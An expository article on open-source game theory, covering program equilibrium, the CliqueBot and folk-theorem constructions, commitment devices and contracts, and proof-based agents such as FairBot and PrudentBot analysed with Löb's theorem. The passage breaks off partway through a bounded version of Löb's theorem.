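# Open-source game theory: agents that read each other's source code, and what they need from a prior

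## The game of submitting programs

Open-source game theory studies games in which every player is a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Ordinary game theory studies what players should do when each one's result depends on everyone's choices, and it usually assumes that no player can inspect another's reasoning. That assumption can fail when the players are programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that one software system can read another's source code much as a company can read another company's bylaws. Being readable changes which outcomes are stable. It also raises the question of what an agent should expect from a program whose full source code it has, when that program may be reading the agent's code too.

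### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most work in the field uses one small game. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, with no binding agreement between them. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) call these the traditional payoffs. Other authors use different numbers, but only the order of the payoffs matters for the basic argument.

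Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it does better whatever the opponent does. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because in each of the other three cells at least one player is cooperating and would gain by defecting. Two players who each do the best they can for themselves therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the puzzle shows a conflict between individual and group rationality.

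Players may also randomise. A *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability, and players then compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by those probabilities. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* on average and cooperating earns 3*p*, so defecting earns 1 + *p* more whatever the value of *p*. The *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Here the best response earns 1 + 4*p*, which the opponent minimises by setting *p* to 0, so the minimax payoff is 1.

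The usual explanation for cooperation in such games is repetition, because a player who defects today has to face the same opponent tomorrow. But some games happen only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give nuclear war as an example, and they include reading code among the other ways to achieve cooperation.

### What the players submit

A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, an observation that goes back to John von Neumann. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) based a game on this observation.

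Take any ordinary game and call it the *base game*. In the *program game*, each player hands in a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other players' source code as input and outputs an action in the base game, and the base game's table then fixes the payoffs. For two players, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(π₁ ‖ π₂) for the action that program π₁ outputs when it reads program π₂. Player 1's payoff in the program game is then

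U₁(π₁, π₂) = u₁( run(π₁ ‖ π₂), run(π₂ ‖ π₁) ),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game, and player 2's payoff has the same form.

Each program can read the other's source code but is not told what action it will output. The simplest programs ignore the source code. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so when they play each other, the player who submitted CooperateBot earns 0 and the player who submitted DefectBot earns 5. Constant programs like these reproduce the base game inside the program game. The program game differs from the base game only because of programs whose output depends on the code they read. These programs give an exact meaning to a promise such as "I will cooperate if you will". In ordinary speech, that promise doesn't specify what happens when both sides make it. A Nash equilibrium of the program game is called a *program equilibrium*.

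Details differ from author to author. Tennenholtz's programs output a mixed strategy, such as "cooperate with probability 0.9". In a related formalism by Kalai and colleagues, as Critch and colleagues describe it, the programs are deterministic and the people who submit them randomise. Tennenholtz also invents a small programming language and uses a formal grammar to define the admissible programs, because each program is a strategy and a game needs a definite set of strategies. Critch and colleagues prove results that hold whatever language the programs are written in.

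### Programs that never stop

An obvious program to write is one that runs the opponent's program and responds to the action it returns. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, noticed that if both players submit such a program, neither ever returns an action, because each run of one program starts a run of the other.

A program game needs a rule about halting. Howard limits every program to a fixed time or a fixed number of steps. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so all its programs halt. In a richer language, he writes, one would have to require that each program reach an action regardless of the other players' programs. He gives any player who submits a faulty program a payoff worse than any in the base game. Another option is to assign a default action to any player whose program doesn't produce one.

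Duclaux and colleagues place the halting condition on the whole set of admissible programs, because whether a program halts depends on its opponent. They call the set *mutually halting* if every program in it halts when it reads any program in it. For example, a copier runs its opponent's program on the copier's own source code and repeats the result. It halts against CooperateBot and DefectBot but runs forever against another copier.

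The choice of rule affects how well programs can predict each other. Howard considers a looser rule, under which a program may run for any finite number of steps. A program could then simulate its opponent for *N* steps, copy the opponent's action if the simulation finishes, and defect if it does not. Larger values of *N* give better forecasters. For every program there is another that can forecast its moves, but no single program can forecast the moves of all programs.

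### How a program can refer to its own text

Many of the programs in this literature need their own source code, either to compare it with the opponent's or to determine what the opponent does when it reads them. Tennenholtz provides a keyword that stands for the text of the program containing it, and Critch and colleagues attach a copy of the source to each agent. These are conveniences that a program can do without. However, it cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself in quotation marks, because the copy would have to be as long as the whole program, which also contains other symbols.

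Howard's solution is a program that consists of a passage of instructions, A, followed by a second copy of A in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the remainder is the same passage in quotation marks. Only the program's own text passes both checks. Howard printed a version in BASIC with eighteen working lines, eighteen lines of data that hold the same text, and a closing END. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The technique, called *quining*, works in every general-purpose programming language.

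### Where the idea came from

R. P. McAfee, of the University of Western Ontario, described the self-recognising program and its use in the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard found both independently and learned of McAfee's work just before his own paper went to print. Howard wanted to clarify Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should choose the decision it would like both to make. He replaced the rational players with programs. He took the idea of players who wear a number on their foreheads, encoding their whole way of deciding, from the economist K. G. Binmore.

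In Howard's imaginary tournament, every program plays every other once. Suppose five entries always defect and five are copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. With his payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection), each defector finishes with 9 points and each self-recogniser with 13. Howard also saw that an extra space in one line makes a different program, so the two versions would defect against each other.

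Conitzer and Oesterheld find the same construction in a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein and again in Tennenholtz, who introduced the term program equilibrium. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Critch and colleagues call the whole area open-source game theory, a name Critch had used in the title of a 2019 paper.

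### The designer and the reader

The program game models the choice of a designer who picks a program in advance, knowing that the opponent's program will read it. Submitting a different program may cause the opponent's program to act differently. The designers have nothing left to decide once they have submitted their programs. This makes the game tractable, since Nash equilibrium applies to it as to any other game. However, Conitzer and Oesterheld write that the approach "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason".

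The program may itself be a general reasoner that reads the opponent's code, predicts what it will do and then picks an action. By then its own code is fixed, and the opponent already has it. The dominance argument seems as strong as ever, because defecting earns more whatever the opponent outputs. Yet the opponent's output may depend on what this agent's code outputs, in which case the agent is more likely to meet cooperation if it cooperates. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the same disagreement for an agent that faces a copy of itself. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, recommends defection, while evidential decision theory, which counts what the act is evidence for, recommends cooperation. They add that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build a learning agent that follows evidential decision theory.

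Having a program's code also doesn't guarantee knowing what it will do. Critch and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof, at most ten characters long, that its opponent will defect. It finds none against DefectBot, even though DefectBot's entire code is an instruction to defect, because no such proof fits into ten characters. Even when programs can search for longer proofs, the outcome isn't always obvious to people. Critch and colleagues argue that if designers cannot foresee the result of a single game between programs they have completely specified, it makes little sense to model those designers as being in equilibrium with one another. They want to study how such programs behave whether or not anyone had good reason to submit them.

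### Hypotheses, priors and a small example

An agent that cannot work out the opponent's action has to weigh possibilities, and the standard way to do so is Bayesian. A *hypothesis* is a possible description of the world, here of what the opponent's program does, that is precise enough to determine a probability for every possible observation. A *prior* is the set of weights, adding up to 1, that the agent gives its hypotheses before it has any evidence. To *update* on an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

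An agent faces an opponent whose code is too tangled to trace. The opponent may be a matcher, which predicts what its opponent will do and does the same, or a coin-flipper, which cooperates with probability ½ against anybody. (Howard's matcher runs on a faster computer, so it always has time to finish the forecast.) The agent's prior gives the matcher 0.2 and the coin-flipper 0.8. The agent runs the opponent's code three times against a program that always cooperates, and the opponent cooperates every time. A matcher would produce that result with probability 1 and a coin-flipper with probability ⅛. Multiplying these probabilities by the priors gives 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to ⅔ for the matcher and ⅓ for the coin-flipper.

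The decision changes with them. Cooperating is worth 3 against the matcher and 1.5 on average against the coin-flipper, while defecting is worth 1 and 3. Under the prior, cooperation has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defection 2.6. After the test runs the figures are 2.5 and about 1.7. (This is evidential reasoning. A causal decision theorist would treat the opponent's move as settled and defect at any weights.)

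The agent's prior omits some possible opponents, though. A program that cooperates with everybody would also have passed all three tests, and the agent should defect against it and collect 5. Because the prior gave that program zero weight, no amount of testing can raise it. A harder case is a program that behaves like a matcher towards every test program but defects against this particular agent. Tests against stand-ins cannot distinguish it from a matcher, because both hypotheses predict the same results, so the ratio of their weights stays where the prior set it. The agent could instead test the opponent's code on the agent's own source code, but that test may never end if the opponent responds by running the agent.

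Much therefore depends on the prior, and the problem is harder when the opponent is also a Bayesian whose actions depend on its beliefs about the agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) describes the behaviour of Bayesian players in infinite games as a core problem of game theory, and attributes the late arrival of the first rich class of rigorous solutions to "reflective difficulties". Programs also run on physical machines, so Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose hypotheses that cover computations and physical states together. What must the prior of a code-reading agent contain? Does it need a theory of the physical world, or can it do without one if it has enough hypotheses about how other programs behave?

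## Program equilibrium and the payoffs it can reach

In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz writes this as a condition on a list of programs (p₁, …, pₙ). For every player *i* and every alternative program p′ᵢ,

Uᵢ(p₁, …, p′ᵢ, …, pₙ) ≤ Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ).

The other players' programs stay the same in this comparison, but their actions may change, which is how cooperation becomes stable in a game played only once.

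### CliqueBot

The self-recognising program of McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz cooperates only with copies of itself, so Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

Suppose that Column has submitted CliqueBot. These are Row's options:

| Row submits | Column's program | Row earns |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | 3 |
| a different program, which defects | defects | 1 |
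| a different program, which cooperates | defects | 0 |
| a different program, which cooperates with probability *q* | defects | 1 − *q* |

Row earns 3 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by deviating. The same holds for Column, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

The dominance argument compared 5 with 3 while holding Column's action fixed. Here Row cannot earn 5, because Row would have to defect while CliqueBot cooperates. CliqueBot cooperates only with a program whose text is identical to its own, and that program cooperates in return.

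Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable, so its designer always earns at least 1. Two DefectBots are still a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. CliqueBot against DefectBot also gives both players 1, but this pair is not an equilibrium, because the player who submitted DefectBot could earn 3 by switching to CliqueBot.

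### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz showed that the same construction works in every finite game, and for many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*, after a result about infinitely repeated games. As van der Hoek and colleagues explain, players in an infinitely repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff, because if one player deviates, the others can punish that player in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but programs can punish a deviation in that round because they read each other before they act.

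The theorem needs two definitions. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if some combination of strategies produces it. It is *individually rational* if every player gets at least the minimax payoff,

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ(s₋ᵢ, aᵢ),

where s₋ᵢ stands for the mixed strategies of everyone except player *i*, and aᵢ for player *i*'s own action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state the theorem as an equivalence. With suitable restrictions to make the programs halt, a list of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational.

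The proof constructs the program. Choose strategies s₁, …, sₙ that produce the desired payoffs. For every pair of players *i* and *j*, also choose m(*i*, *j*), which is the strategy *j* uses when the others hold *i* to the minimax payoff. All the players submit one and the same text, which contains both sets of strategies. A keyword in the text stands for the number of the player who submitted it, so identical texts can still give different players different actions. Player *j*'s copy then runs as follows:

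1. It compares each other player's text with its own.
2. If player *i*'s text is different, it plays m(*i*, *j*) and stops.
3. If all the texts match, it plays sⱼ.

When everyone submits this text, the programs play the chosen strategies and player *i* earns uᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ). If player *i* alone submits something else, every other program finds the mismatch and plays its part in the punishment. The punishing strategies were chosen so that player *i* can't earn more than vᵢ, whatever its program does. The original payoff was at least vᵢ, so player *i* gains nothing by deviating. CliqueBot is the special case in which both players cooperate on a match and the punishment is to defect.

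The other half of the equivalence, that every program equilibrium gives each player at least the minimax payoff, has a short proof for two players. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game has a mixed strategy that earns at least the minimax payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. A player earning less than that could do better by submitting a program that ignores its input and plays this strategy. The opponent's program could read it but could not push the average payoff below the minimax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program with this guarantee is DefectBot.

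The proof does not require that punishing be good for the punisher. In some games punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, and a person might decide against it when the time came, but a submitted program carries out the threat anyway. The proof also covers only one player deviating at a time. If two players deviate together, the remaining programs punish the one with the lower number, and the pair may gain overall. Barasz and colleagues credit Monderer and Tennenholtz with an answer, equilibria that are safe against coalitions.

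### Separate coins and shared coins

Whether a payoff is feasible depends on how the players can randomise. Cooper and colleagues call payoffs *feasible without correlation* if the players can produce them by randomising independently, and *feasible with correlation* if the players can produce them with any joint distribution over their actions, for example by all acting on the same coin toss. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that are feasible without correlation.

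In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the difference doesn't matter. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, then on average

Row earns 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*, and Column earns 1 + 4*p* − *q* − *pq*.

If a shared coin decides which player defects while the other cooperates, each gets 2.5 on average. They also average 2.5 if each cooperates independently with a probability of about 0.63. Independent randomization can also produce every other pair of average payoffs that a shared coin could produce in this game.

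But there are games in which the difference is large. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give one in which each player either fights or relinquishes:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting always does better than relinquishing, and the minimax payoff is 2. If a shared coin decides who fights and who relinquishes, each player expects 5. With separate coins, the players sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each fights with probability *f*, each expects 2*f*² + 10*f*(1 − *f*), which has a maximum of 3⅛ at *f* = ⅝. Kalai and colleagues report the same maximum for Tennenholtz's programs in a close variant of this game.

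If all the programs can read the same random sequence, they can use the proof's method to reach 5 each. When the programs match, the sequence determines which player fights. When they don't match, the program fights, so a player who deviates gets at most 2.

### Many equilibria

Suppose that Row always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Column cooperates half the time. Row earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Column earns 3 half the time and 5 otherwise, for an average of 4. Both averages exceed the minimax payoff of 1, so by the folk theorem some program equilibrium produces this outcome. The program that supports it plays these two strategies if the players' programs match and defects if they don't.

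Row would prefer the equal arrangement but can't reach it alone, because if Row submits any other program, Column's program defects and Row earns at most 1. Column can demand even more. When Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row earns 3*q* and Column earns 5 − 2*q*. Row's payoff falls to 1 at *q* = ⅓, where Column earns 4⅓. At any lower *q*, Row would do better by submitting DefectBot. Every arrangement between this extreme and its mirror image is also an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection.

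The folk theorem therefore shows which outcomes are possible, but it doesn't select one or explain how players come to submit matching texts. If Row submits the program that gives each player 3 while Column submits the one that gives Column 4, each program finds a mismatch and defects, and both players earn 1, even though each had a reasonable equilibrium in mind.

Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts. A seller and a buyer may each sign any of them, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without communicating, but probably will if they can talk first, even without making binding promises. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that it may be desirable to offer players a narrower set of commitments that supports only efficient outcomes or only fair ones. Whoever designs the set would then make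 part of the choice for the players.

### Commitment devices and contracts

In the model of Kalai and colleagues, a *commitment device* chooses a player's action in response to the opponent's device. The device can be a program or a lawyer. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer, or no lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one they cooperate.

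A flexible lawyer plays the same role as CliqueBot under easier conditions, because there are only a few types of lawyer and the lawyers know one another's types. In the program game, a player can submit any text, and CliqueBot is not always the best choice. If the opponent's program cooperates only with some other text, the player does better by submitting that text.

A device responds to the opponent's device, not to the action that device produces. Kalai and colleagues show why this matters with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No two final prices can satisfy both promises, since each would have to be $50 below the other. But if each promise refers to the price printed in the other shop's advertisement, both shops charge $450. Programs that read source code avoid the circularity in the same way, as long as they can decide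 what to do from the text alone.

Without an outside coin, this model yields a folk theorem for two-player games that covers all individually rational payoffs feasible with correlation. Each player submits a description of a joint distribution over actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and use it to draw a pair of actions from the distribution. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 sum to 1.3, leaving 0.3. In the fighting game, the description might have Row fight if the result is below ½ and Column fight otherwise, so here Row would fight. As long as one player picks a number uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random, so the other player can't bias it.

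If the descriptions differ, both players use their fall-back actions. Each player draws this action in advance from the strategy that holds the opponent to the minimax payoff. Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that can respond to the action the other player has drawn, since such a device could evade the punishment. Players can also choose to play the original game without any commitment.

These devices reach more outcomes than Tennenholtz's programs do, even though each device outputs a definite action and his programs can output mixed strategies. Kalai and colleagues explain that Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player submits one program for certain, while players in their own model may randomise over which device to submit. The random number inside each device lets the two players coordinate.

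Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, let players write contracts that depend on the other players' contracts. Each contract must be expressible in a formal language. It takes as input the *Gödel codes* of the other contracts, which are numbers that encode their text, and returns an action. Under complete information, a folk theorem again describes the outcomes these contracts can support. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, place all this work in one literature. They note that much of it restricts the available contracts to avoid an infinite regress, in which each contract depends on another that depends on it in turn.

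Folk theorems thus appear whether the players submit programs, devices or contracts. In all three settings, each player's commitment can depend on the other's, and a player who deviates from the agreement can be made worse off for it.

### One extra space

The equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof require the players to submit exactly the same text. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls the CliqueBot equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". Howard had already noticed that an extra space is enough to destroy cooperation. In an interview by Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Both programs express the same rule, but they defect against each other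 because their text differs.

If two designers each write their own version of CliqueBot and the texts match with probability *m*, each designer's expected payoff is 3*m* + (1 − *m*), or 1 + 2*m*. With a one in a hundred chance of a match, that is 1.02, barely more than the 1 each would get if both submitted DefectBot.

The theorem still holds, since CliqueBot is the best reply to itself. The objection is that independent designers are unlikely to write the same text. Oesterheld accepts that players who can talk beforehand may agree on a program, and people sign identical contracts every day. The objection is strongest when designers work separately, perhaps at different times, on programs that do much more than play one game. Oesterheld also says in the interview that researchers usually leave the notion of robustness informal. It isn't clear, for instance, how severely a program should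 punish an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time.

One possible repair is to give CliqueBot a list of acceptable programs. Barasz and colleagues find this still brittle, because someone has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list. CliqueBot still can't work out whether an unfamiliar opponent is worth cooperating with.

A looser textual test is worse. If a program cooperates with any opponent whose code contains a certain word, an opponent can include that word, defect, and earn 5. Something like this seems to have happened in an early programming tournament that Oesterheld describes to Filan. Many entries searched for particular words, and Oesterheld recalls that the winner contained such words but still defected. CliqueBot's strict test is safe because the only text that passes it is certain to cooperate. A program that accepts other texts needs another way to determine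 how they will act.

Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no general method can decide whether two programs behave the same way, so a program cannot always compare behaviour instead of source text. It is also unclear how to define "the same behaviour". Filan observes that Oesterheld's two reworded programs behave differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. A test for identical behaviour on every input would therefore classify them as different, although their designers wanted the same thing.

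Van der Hoek and colleagues propose a different approach, in which programs state conditions on one another's actions and an outcome is acceptable if it satisfies all the conditions. Two programs that each cooperate if the other does can cooperate even if their text differs, but mutual defection also satisfies their conditions. If one program's condition is to match its opponent's action and the other's is to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both. For this reason, Barasz and colleagues object that the approach doesn't give an algorithm for choosing an action.

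A program can instead check only whether its opponent will cooperate after reading the program's code. The result depends on spaces or wording only if the opponent's behaviour does. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, while simulation-based programs run the opponent's code to find out.

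## Programs that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In the version that Barasz and colleagues define, it looks for proofs in *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs because numbers can encode both programs and proofs, so "this program cooperates when it reads that one" becomes a statement about numbers. Writing X(Y) = C for "X cooperates when it reads Y", FairBot's rule is

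FairBot(X) = C if PA proves that X(FairBot) = C, and D otherwise.

It is easy to work out what FairBot does against constant programs. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and both players earn 3. PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects and both earn 1. The result is harder to work out when FairBot plays a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit the rule.

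Two copies of a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs cooperate with each other, but most people expect them to defect. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. They usually reasoned that a proof that FairBot cooperates would have to contain a proof that FairBot finds a proof, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

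### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ φ for "the system proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical sentence stating that a proof of φ exists. For any system that includes PA, Löb's theorem states:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a trustworthy system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. One might expect such a system to prove this implication for every φ, so proving it looks like too weak a condition to guarantee a proof of φ.

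The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to its own provability:

Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ).

In words, Ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". A technique like quining can express this sentence in arithmetic. The proof also relies on what the system can prove about its own proofs. If the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. It also proves that the consequences of provable sentences are provable, and that any provable sentence is provably provable.

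1. By the construction of Ψ, ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → φ).
2. Since the system proves this implication, ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ).
3. Since ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, it follows that ⊢ □Ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption ⊢ □φ → φ, so ⊢ □Ψ → φ.
5. But □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, so ⊢ Ψ.
6. Therefore ⊢ □Ψ, and by line 4, ⊢ φ.

The six-line argument never works through a chain of proofs about proofs, but Critch and colleagues find it hard to relate Ψ to anything the programs do. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof that refers to itself: this is a proof of φ, so φ is provable, so φ.

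### Two FairBots

Let φ be the sentence FairBot(FairBot) = C. If a proof of φ exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes φ true. PA can prove this from FairBot's code, so ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ φ, so both copies find a proof of φ and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

In this derivation a single sentence describes both players, because they are copies. Barasz and colleagues give another that doesn't require the players to be copies. Suppose two designers write FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ separately. Let A be the sentence that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the sentence that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

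1. FairBot₂ cooperates if A is provable, and FairBot₁ cooperates if B is provable, so ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A.
2. Together these give ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. From lines 2 and 3, ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem applied to "A and B", ⊢ A ∧ B.

The derivation uses only what the two programs do when they find a proof. The extra space that makes two CliqueBots defect therefore has no effect here, and the programs can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common one in which the derivation can be carried out. In an extreme case given by Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even though one uses PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent and the other uses PA plus an axiom that PA is inconsistent.

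Löb's theorem leads to cooperation rather than defection because FairBot's code treats the two actions differently. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation, and defects only when its search for that proof fails. It has no instruction to defect if it finds a proof of defection, so PA can't derive "if FairBot's defection is provable, then FairBot defects" from the code. Without that statement, Löb's theorem can't be used to prove defection.

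A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent cooperates, and that proof must be correct. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem and soundness to show that two FairBots form a program equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, the two FairBots cooperate, so each designer earns 3. A designer who switches to a program that defects against FairBot earns 1, because FairBot also defects, and one who switches to another program that cooperates earns at most 3.

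### PrudentBot and the modal agents

FairBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, although it could safely earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. Their remedy is PrudentBot, which applies one more test before it cooperates:

PrudentBot(X) = C if PA proves that X(PrudentBot) = C and PA+1 proves that X(DefectBot) = D, and D otherwise.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the added test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5.

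FairBot passes the test, but only because PrudentBot uses the stronger system for it. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if PA proved that even one sentence has no proof in PA, it would prove its own consistency. That consistency can be written as □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, with ⊥ as φ, if PA proved this statement, it would also prove ⊥. (This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.) PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

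Once FairBot has passed this test, PrudentBot and FairBot are in the same position as two FairBots. Each cooperates if the other's cooperation is provable, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy for the same reason, since the copy also defects against DefectBot and so passes the test. If PrudentBot ran the added test in PA alone, it would not cooperate with its copy. A system much stronger than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

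FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*. The action of such an agent depends only on whether certain statements are provable, and these statements concern what the opponent does against the agent itself or against simpler agents. If X(Y) alone stands for "X cooperates with Y", their rules are

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot),

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

Formulas like these belong to *provability logic*, the logic of the symbol □. Kripke semantics is the standard method for deciding which of them are true. For modal agents, the method consists of filling in a table whose columns are levels numbered from 0. A sentence □φ is true at a given level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every sentence □φ is true there. Each row is then filled in from left to right until its value stops changing, and that final value is the agent's real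 action.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |

Level 0 represents an inconsistent system, in which everything is provable, so FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot. At level 1 FairBot has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects at that level and every later one. The level at which a row stops changing also shows how strong a system must be to prove the outcome. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1.

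A short calculation therefore gives the outcome of a match between agents that search through infinitely many proofs. Two of the authors wrote a program that does this calculation, and according to Critch and colleagues it is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

The added test in PrudentBot is necessary. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that never checks how its opponent treats a third program can cooperate with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot. However, they found no satisfactory sense in which one modal agent is the best. Against an opponent that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot, FairBot scores 3 and PrudentBot scores 1, so which of the two does better depends on the other programs in the game.

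### Searches that stop

FairBot should defect if no proof of cooperation exists, but a program that checks proofs one by one would then search forever. The unlimited FairBot is therefore a formula that no designer could submit as a program that halts. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", limits the search. DupocBot(*k*) checks every text of up to *k* characters, cooperates if one of them is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

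The limit must be large enough for the proofs the program needs to find. Ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, but Critch and colleagues think a billion, or around 200,000 pages, should be enough in any reasonable proof language. It isn't obvious that any limit is enough when DupocBot plays against itself, because Löb's argument moves from "φ is provable" to "it is provable that φ is provable", and proving that a proof exists also takes up characters.

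Critch has proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*, and let □ₙ*p* mean that *p* has a proof of at most *n* characters. Let *f* be an increasing computable function that grows at least as fast as some constant times the logarithm of *k*. Suppose that for some number *k*₁,

⊢ for all *k* > *k*₁, □_f(k) *p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*].

Then there is a threshold *k*₂ such that

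⊢ for all *k* > *k*₂, *p*[*k*].

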